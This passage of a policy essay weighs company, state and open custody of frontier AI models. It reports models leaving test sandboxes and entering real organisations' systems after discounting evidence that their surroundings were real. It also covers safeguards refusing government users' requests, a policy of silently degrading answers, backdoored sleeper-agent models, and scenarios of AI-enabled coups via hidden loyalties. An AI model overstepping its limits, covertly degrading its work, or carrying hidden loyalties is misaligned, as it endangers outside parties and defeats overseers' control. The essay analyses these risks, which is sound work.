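His argument is plausible, but he offers no figures, and attacks that people decide against leave no trace. The 2026 cases show that fear of exposure did not stop everyone. Attackers who use stolen keys have less reason to fear it because the logs link their activity to the wrong customer, although the logs still record what they did. Saxe does not want closed models to be scarcer. He thinks defenders should have had access to Mythos, partly because Anthropic could watch for misuse of it.

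Some of the misuse that a developer blocks moves to other models. After the bans of May 2026, the operator of the virologists' platform reprogrammed it to send biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. A bird-flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help, so blocking the stronger ones did limit the help the researcher got. The gain is smaller when a competitor offers an equally capable model with fewer restrictions. Even if several developers all keep their models closed, a malicious customer can use the one with the weakest safeguards.

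### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can also use a closed service to learn from the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted examples of Claude writing code, using software tools and reasoning through problems. Each request could look innocent, so investigators had to look for similar prompts sent at coordinated times across thousands of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

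The practice continued despite disclosure and bans. By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it had reported for all three companies in February. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

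Other organisations have described the same behaviour. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got round its access limits to collect its models' answers. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to distil American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

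It is much less clear how much the copying helps. The number of exchanges measures a rival's effort, not how much its model learned. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models, a claim that also supports the chip export controls it favours. It reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A classifier that blocks questions about viruses would not prevent this kind of spread, because general reasoning is useful for nearly everything and Claude's safeguards do not pass to the copy.

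Stricter limits seem to make distillation harder. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities and gave up. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. A developer can therefore protect its best model by selling it to fewer people, but it loses income and denies honest customers access.

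Unauthorised resellers make all of this harder to control. They open accounts in bulk with false identities or stolen payment cards and pass on requests from many customers, so the developer can't tell who is using its model. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them, which lets a laboratory obtain Claude's answers without opening an account. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such records for training, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

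### Borrowed access and stolen weights

When a developer limits a model to trusted organisations, people inside those organisations can still misuse their access. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier, but said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond that supplier or affected its own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

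The group reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. It had access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), called the leak "bound to happen" because about 40 companies had access and thousands of their employees could probably use the model. If 4,000 people each had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in (again invented figures), the chance of at least one leak that year would be 98%. Lindner also said that China must already have broken in, but he gave no evidence beyond how easily the forum members had gained access.

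Anyone who steals the weights escapes the classifiers, the identity checks and the logs. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues described five levels of protection. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought the fifth was not yet achievable and would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

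Developers disclose only part of their current security, because a full account would help thieves. Anthropic designed the stronger protections it introduced in May 2025 to stop criminal groups and ordinary corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Outsiders cannot tell how much any laboratory has improved since then. In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to get access to a Claude model before its release. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach that model failed, and the keys stolen in that case came from customers' systems rather than its own. This offers some reassurance about criminals, but little about a determined state, whose theft might go unnoticed.

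### Accidents in the developers' own tests

Safeguards around a public service do not protect against a developer's mistakes with the unprotected version of a model. To measure how well a model can hack, testers usually switch off its cyber safeguards and put it in a closed environment with practice targets. After OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations.

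A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

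By early September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. It arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

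Like the Hugging Face break-in, these were accidents rather than misuse. But the developers had exclusive control of the unprotected versions and still did not keep them away from other people's computers. Anthropic found its first three cases only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review old records.

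## Are governments and defence contractors safer custodians?

Accidents like these are one reason to want the state to hold the most capable models. A company competes for customers and has no power over a careless rival or a foreign thief, while a government can pass laws, make arrests and employ spies. Governments have also kept nuclear weapons, deadly germs and hacking tools for decades, so anyone can check how well they guarded them.

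### The case for a state custodian

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, and said that leaving it to one would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

The state's first advantage is legal authority. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress put nuclear weapons under a government commission and made information about bomb design secret from the moment anyone worked it out, even outside government. A similar law for AI would bind every American developer, including the one with the weakest safeguards. No company can impose such rules on its competitors.

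Governments also have more practice at keeping secrets from other states. They vet staff at length, keep sensitive files on networks with no internet connection and prosecute people who leak. Their intelligence agencies may also learn of an attack before it begins. Anthropic can see what a group asks Claude, but an agency may already know who belongs to the group and whom it plans to attack.

Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. This advantage shrinks when a programme is secret, because voters cannot judge a programme they do not know about. Secrecy also keeps out independent experts who might notice a mistake.

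### Contractors and the second lock

Governments buy much of their technology, so state custody usually involves private firms. Alexander Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the armed forces. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that software engineers have a duty to help defend the country that made their companies possible. They also argue that America's enemies will not wait while Americans debate whether to build AI weapons. They criticise Google for giving up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees protested in 2018. They write that if a marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that the same goes for software. They think the public can go on debating whether to use force abroad while the country equips the people it sends.

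US defence secretary Pete Hegseth turned a version of this argument into policy in January 2026, when he ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a supplier the armed forces depend on should not keep control over lawful military uses.

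This is a serious argument, because nobody elected AI company executives either. A private veto over military operations would itself concentrate power in a few hands. Konwinski's complaint that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make a decision also applies here.

The counterargument is that a developer's own limits add a second safeguard, because an official who wants to misuse a model must get past the supplier as well as the law. The law may also be a weak safeguard, since the government's own lawyers often decide in secret what it permits, and legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could read everybody's messages.

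But a company's refusal can stop an abusive government order only if every other capable supplier also refuses. Suppose that four companies could do the job and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing (an invented figure). The chance that all four would refuse is only about 41%. A government that can choose its supplier can look for one that will comply, just as a criminal can look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

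### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The two sides tested these arguments in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Defense Department had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

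In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or compel it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods that national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

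Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for agencies that needed to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a letter dated 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created to guard against adversaries sabotaging military computer systems. On the morning of 4 March, the day the letter arrived, his under secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating with Amodei by email and told him that "we are very close here".

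Michael had justified the label in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception for a prohibited use. If so, the department's worry was reasonable, because officers cannot always wait for a company's approval.

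The fear of sabotage was less well founded. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though she agreed that the department could choose another supplier.

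Anthropic had challenged a second designation, made under a different law, in Washington, and lost by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The judges held that the President and the Secretary must balance such risks. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has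 reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Both camps can cite this record. The second check, Anthropic's, was mostly a promise in a contract, since the company had no way to see a breach, and the department found another supplier the same day. The Pentagon's claim that the company had direct control is therefore hard to believe. But a government that threatens to ruin a supplier for refusing two uses also makes the next supplier less likely to refuse anything. Hegseth's approach weakened an outside check on officials without replacing it.

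### The order of 12 June

The government next restricted public access. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Since Anthropic could not tell which users were American, it shut both models down worldwide.

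The government never published the order, but an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. According to Just Security, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done this for chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

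The restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been revenge for the Pentagon dispute, as some observers suspected, but fear of cyberattacks probably played a part. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Access came back in stages:

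| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone |
| 26 June | The government let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide |

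American Companies, a business website, gives the date of the partial return, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) also places it a few days before the controls ended. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and work more closely with the government. It added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests.

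During the 18 days it lasted, the order could have stopped only attackers who knew the technique and needed Fable 5 in particular. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same flaws. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.2, the model that worried Saxe, within days of the order, so an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to it.

The shutdown may also have helped by giving Anthropic time to build the new classifier and by interrupting any rival that was trying to distil Fable 5. But Anthropic could have built the classifier while keeping the model on sale, and the order took both models away from foreign employees who might have contributed. People who used Fable 5 to secure their own software lost it as well.

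Officials could reasonably have thought a short pause was worth these drawbacks, because they could reverse a shutdown but not an attack on a power grid. Their method is harder to defend. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever dangers they happen to hear about. A developer that finds an alarming ability in its next model may then keep quiet about it, and the government would lose the early warning that is supposed to be one of its strengths.

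### What states have lost control of

States have had great success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, and no terrorist group has obtained one. This is partly because most governments did not want a bomb, but guards, treaties and inspections also helped.

Even so, one insider helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment company. In 1974, he helped translate designs for its latest centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 knowing the centrifuges' designs and suppliers, and Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich uranium for the bombs it tested in 1998. Ruud Lubbers, who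 was a Dutch minister when Khan left, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone so that the agency could watch him.

Pakistan trusted A. Q. Khan with its uranium enrichment programme, and for more than a decade from the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It also supplied Libya with a bomb design. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. The physical difficulty of enriching uranium limited the damage. Libya had the drawings and thousands of parts but never got an enrichment plant working.

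The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. On 2 April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that the next shift started the machines without replacing it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where victims had been and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The authorities had blamed bad meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the army's responsibility only in 1992. Secrecy did not prevent the accident, and it kept doctors from learning what they were treating.

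In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government employee who had worked for decades to protect people from anthrax.

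The closest precedent for AI is EternalBlue, a program that the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to break into Windows computers. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. When the NSA learned that someone had taken its tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online. Investigators have never publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools.

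On 12 May, 59 days after the patch came out, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. On 27 June, the NotPetya attack, which both governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, used EternalBlue and stolen passwords to spread from Ukraine worldwide. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. In both cases, another state used a weapon that the NSA had built and lost control of.

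A tool can also leak through use. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools from an attack it had observed.

These cases show that secrecy and vetting do not eliminate disloyal insiders and careless operators, the two problems that worry AI developers. They are not evidence that states are worse custodians than companies, because people remember the failures and nobody can count the thefts that guards prevented.

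### Which lessons apply to software

The cases differ in what a thief could do with what had leaked:

| | Enriched uranium | Anthrax spores | EternalBlue | Weights of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief make copies? | No | Yes, by growing more | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
| Will the owner notice the loss? | Usually | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| What else does an attacker need? | A bomb design, engineers and a workshop | Skill in preparing and spreading spores | An ordinary computer | Powerful computers, which anyone can rent |
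| Can defenders make it useless? | No | Partly, with drugs and vaccines | Yes, by repairing the flaw | No, but they can repair flaws it finds |

Khan's case supports the view that nuclear history is a better guide to controlling chips than to guarding weights, because his drawings were easier to move than the machines. Investigators later found bomb designs on the computers of Swiss members of his network, and nobody can be sure how many copies exist.

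Like EternalBlue, model weights are easy to copy. Losing them is more dangerous in one respect, because Microsoft's patch made EternalBlue harmless on every machine that installed it, while a stolen model could still be used to find new flaws. But weights are far larger files than a hacking tool, so a well-run laboratory has a better chance of noticing someone sending them out.

A state would also have to use its AI models much more widely than it uses nuclear weapons. A warhead can sit under guard for 30 years, but a model is useful only if analysts, engineers and soldiers can consult it every day, and each of them is a possible source of leaks. Defence contractors would multiply the number of people with access, as Urenco's subcontractor did. Moving a model from a company to a ministry might replace thousands of paying customers with thousands of cleared employees. That would considerably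 reduce bottom-up misuse, but the model would still be far less secure than a missile silo.

### A legal power to block a model

In both disputes of 2026, officials used laws that Congress had written for other purposes. A government could instead leave models with companies and have a specific power to stop a dangerous one. In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or delay uses that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The rules would apply to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research.

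On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

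Critics of Anthropic's draft bill preferred the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators under the draft would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that a judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm that might come from leaving it available. The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety without letting the department set its own standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

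Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He said the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers, and promised to revise the part on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, finds this far too weak for irreversible dangers. He would let officials take a model down and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. He also takes the risk of abuse seriously and thinks the June order did lasting damage to relations with allies.

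If the draft had applied to the June order, the department would have had to tell a judge what it feared and why the danger was imminent. It would probably have lost if weaker models could find the same flaws. Under Mowshowitz's approach, Fable 5 would still have gone offline, but Anthropic would have had a quick hearing and a stated reason. That seems better for closed models, since a developer can switch one back on if the officials turn out to be wrong. But if Cimino is right that export controls would survive the bill, officials could still send another secret letter.

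Neither approach helps once a developer has published a model's weights, so for open-weight models the review would have to come before release. American judges also have little power over a developer in Beijing. In March 1979, the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Wisconsin published much the same information.

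## Could those who hold concentrated control cause the catastrophe themselves?

A law that lets officials block a model protects the public only while officials and companies obey it. The worst top-down misuse would be a seizure of power by people who no longer have to obey the law. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published the paper. Its scenarios depend partly on technology that does not exist yet, such as armies of autonomous robots.

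### Taking power without followers

Coup plotters have always needed many other people to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he fled within a week. When Communist hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, KGB commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make such refusals irrelevant.

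One way a leader could seize power is to replace people with AI workers loyal to that leader. A president could begin legally, by giving the jobs of officials, analysts and eventually soldiers to AI systems that do the work better or more cheaply. Trusted appointees would then set up the systems to obey the president instead of the constitution. Once enough of the state ran on them, the president could order them to arrest opponents or ignore an election result. Some human soldiers and clerks would refuse, resign or warn a journalist, but these systems would not. A supplier's built-in limits, like those the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop, could block such orders, unless the president can find a supplier that has none.

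Someone inside an AI company could also seize power through hidden loyalties, without holding public office. An executive, or a few engineers with enough access, could train a model to behave normally until an opportunity arises and then serve them. The model could pass this loyalty on to the successors it helps build. If the armed forces tested these systems and found nothing wrong, they could install them in robots and command networks. The systems could then act together for the plotters, who would not have to win over a general. The plotters might not need most of the army either, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out.

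Experiments support one step of this story. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Such a trigger is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, and nobody has shown that a model could pass that loyalty through several generations of models unnoticed. But companies can change a model's behaviour without telling its users. The Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised could silently worsen answers for people who seemed to be training competing models. The motive was commercial, and Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

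The remaining route is exclusive access to more capable AI. If AI takes over much of the research at one laboratory, its internal models may become far more capable than any on sale. Insiders could then use a vast number of copies for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. Past plotters would have needed whole departments of experts for that work, any of whom might have exposed the plan. The insiders could use each advantage to gain another until no institution could resist them.

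The essay *mythos and ai enabled coups* applies this idea to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Glasswing strengthened important defenders before attackers had a similar model, but it also let a few private actors decide who could prepare. This was far from a coup, because many organisations had access and they used the model to repair software. But a company could have kept such a model for itself without telling anyone.

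Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each route:

| Route | Whose refusal it makes irrelevant | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to a leader | Soldiers and civil servants | Government systems put the law above any one person's orders; no individual commands enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Hidden loyalties | Commanders who would reject openly disloyal systems | Independent experts audit training and finished models; the armed forces buy from several suppliers |
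| Exclusive access | Experts and rival institutions | Developers share strong models with several independent bodies and tell overseers about new capabilities; logs record internal use |

Some of these safeguards conflict with measures against theft. Sharing a model with more independent bodies makes it harder for one group to misuse it in secret, but every new holder is another possible source of a leak. The safeguards also often restrain the same people who would have to adopt them. Early adoption is more realistic, because few leaders can yet be sure that a coup would benefit them rather than their rivals.

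Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, so the case for taking one seriously rests on reasoning about scenarios. That reasoning is strongest for the scenario in which AI replaces human workers, because governments and armies have ordinary reasons to automate, and doing so would, as a side effect, remove people who could refuse to take part in a coup.

### One project or several

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless other dangers make it necessary. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs those dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.

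The race between Western companies gives each of them a reason to skimp on safety, and a single project would end it. The gain might be modest, because regulation could also slow the race and teams inside one project might compete with each other. Competitors also prompt each other to check for problems. Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and a sole developer would have had no rival to prompt such a search.

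Pooling American chips in a single project could ease or intensify the race with China. The United States might build a bigger lead and could then slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large bureaucracy might waste the American advantage. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause.

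Centralising improves security in some ways, since the government would have fewer systems to protect and could give them its best defences. But the project would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have as many staff and buildings to guard as several companies do. Forethought concludes that centralising is more likely to keep model weights away from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. Stopping less capable thieves would still help against bottom-up misuse.

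The damage to checks on power is easier to predict. No other Western developer would have the expertise to expose the project's wrongdoing, or a commercial reason to sell the public models nearly as good. The project would also work more closely with the government than any of several companies could, if only because the president's attention is limited. A legislature could require the project to license its models to competing firms and forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But the project might ignore these rules once it was powerful enough, whereas companies in a competitive market sell their models because they need the income.

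Forethought thinks, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably be harmful on balance. It also thinks that a well-designed version of either arrangement, one project or several, would be better than a bad version of the other. The essay and *AI-Enabled Coups* have authors at the same institution and share much of the same outlook, so the essay does not independently confirm the fear of coups. Its conclusion could also change if the spread of world-ending technology turned out to be the larger danger, and it does not model that comparison. The alternative it considers is a handful of well-guarded projects, so its argument is a reason to avoid a monopoly but gives little support to publishing the weights of the most capable models.

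### The objection to a permissioned frontier

Critics in the liberal tradition, which distrusts any authority that nobody can challenge, object to gated access even when there are several gatekeepers. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued against early proposals to license advanced models. He reasoned that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so regulators who want to guarantee safety must deny people direct access to the model and allow them only a narrow service. The few with full access would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

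Howard expected this advantage to attract the wrong people. He thought those who wanted power would steal the weights, train their own models or work their way into the companies and agencies that controlled access, and that a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He preferred to regulate dangerous uses and secure places such as chemical laboratories, while letting the public use the full power of AI to defend itself.

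Howard's strongest point is about who seeks control, because vetting those who control AI today reveals little about their successors. Other parts of his case are now weaker. He estimated that joining the leading developers would cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford, but Konwinski now puts the cost in the billions. Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful because harm requires somebody to use it. However, the models that broke into outside companies in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests, with no customers involved.

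Konwinski describes the current arrangement as a "permissioned frontier", in which researchers can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. He compares it with the early internet, which telecommunications companies might have closed if people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee had not built it on open standards. He also argues that safety depends on error correction, as it does in medicine and aviation, and that outsiders must be able to find a developer's mistakes. He proposes a research commons with its own large computers, funded by governments, donors and companies.

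Open standards are a weaker precedent than he suggests, because a person who misuses a web protocol gains little advantage over others. The argument about error correction is stronger, but it supports giving access to many capable researchers rather than to everyone.

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), want the debate to move to that middle ground. They think both camps have a legitimate fear, but that society doesn't have to choose between unsafe AI and consolidated power. They note that governments kept the details of nuclear weapons secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to criticise official policy. With AI, fewer and fewer outsiders understand how developers build the best systems. Asawa and Gonzalez propose non-profit institutions with lasting public and private funding to do advanced research, study models through secure access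 and advise lawmakers.

Such institutions could tell a legislature when a company's claims were false, but they could not compel the company to do anything. A government that funded them could also cut their budget. Asawa and Gonzalez only outline these institutions and don't say who would appoint the staff.

### Why open weights do not balance power by themselves

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same model but not the same computing power to run it. If a company has a million AI chips and a university has a thousand, the company can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same open-weight model. The company may also have a better, unreleased model. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that computers became smaller and more widespread after the 1970s, whereas AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres. The few who can pay for them may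 keep most of the gains.

Some advocates of openness acknowledge its limits. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded research commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that having fewer resources will lead its researchers to ideas those companies overlook. Asawa and Gonzalez see a dilemma, because weak open models are safe to release but leave power concentrated, while nobody could enforce safeguards on a model strong enough to compete with the best once it was released.

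Open weights still give people some independence. A newspaper or an opposition party that runs its own model keeps it even if a company closes its account, and the company cannot read its requests. Independent researchers can also search the weights for hidden behaviour, though they may not find it. These benefits would matter most against a custodian that was slowly tightening its control, and least against one that already had a decisive lead. In the invented example with 1,000 dangerous outsiders, release was worthwhile only if it reduced the danger from custodians by more than a tenth, and this independence might or might not be enough to do that.

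Forethought suggests limiting the lead more directly by requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would keep competitors close behind without releasing the weights to the public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders may be able to monitor a custodian even if they cannot match it. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff moved into the company's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their publications (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

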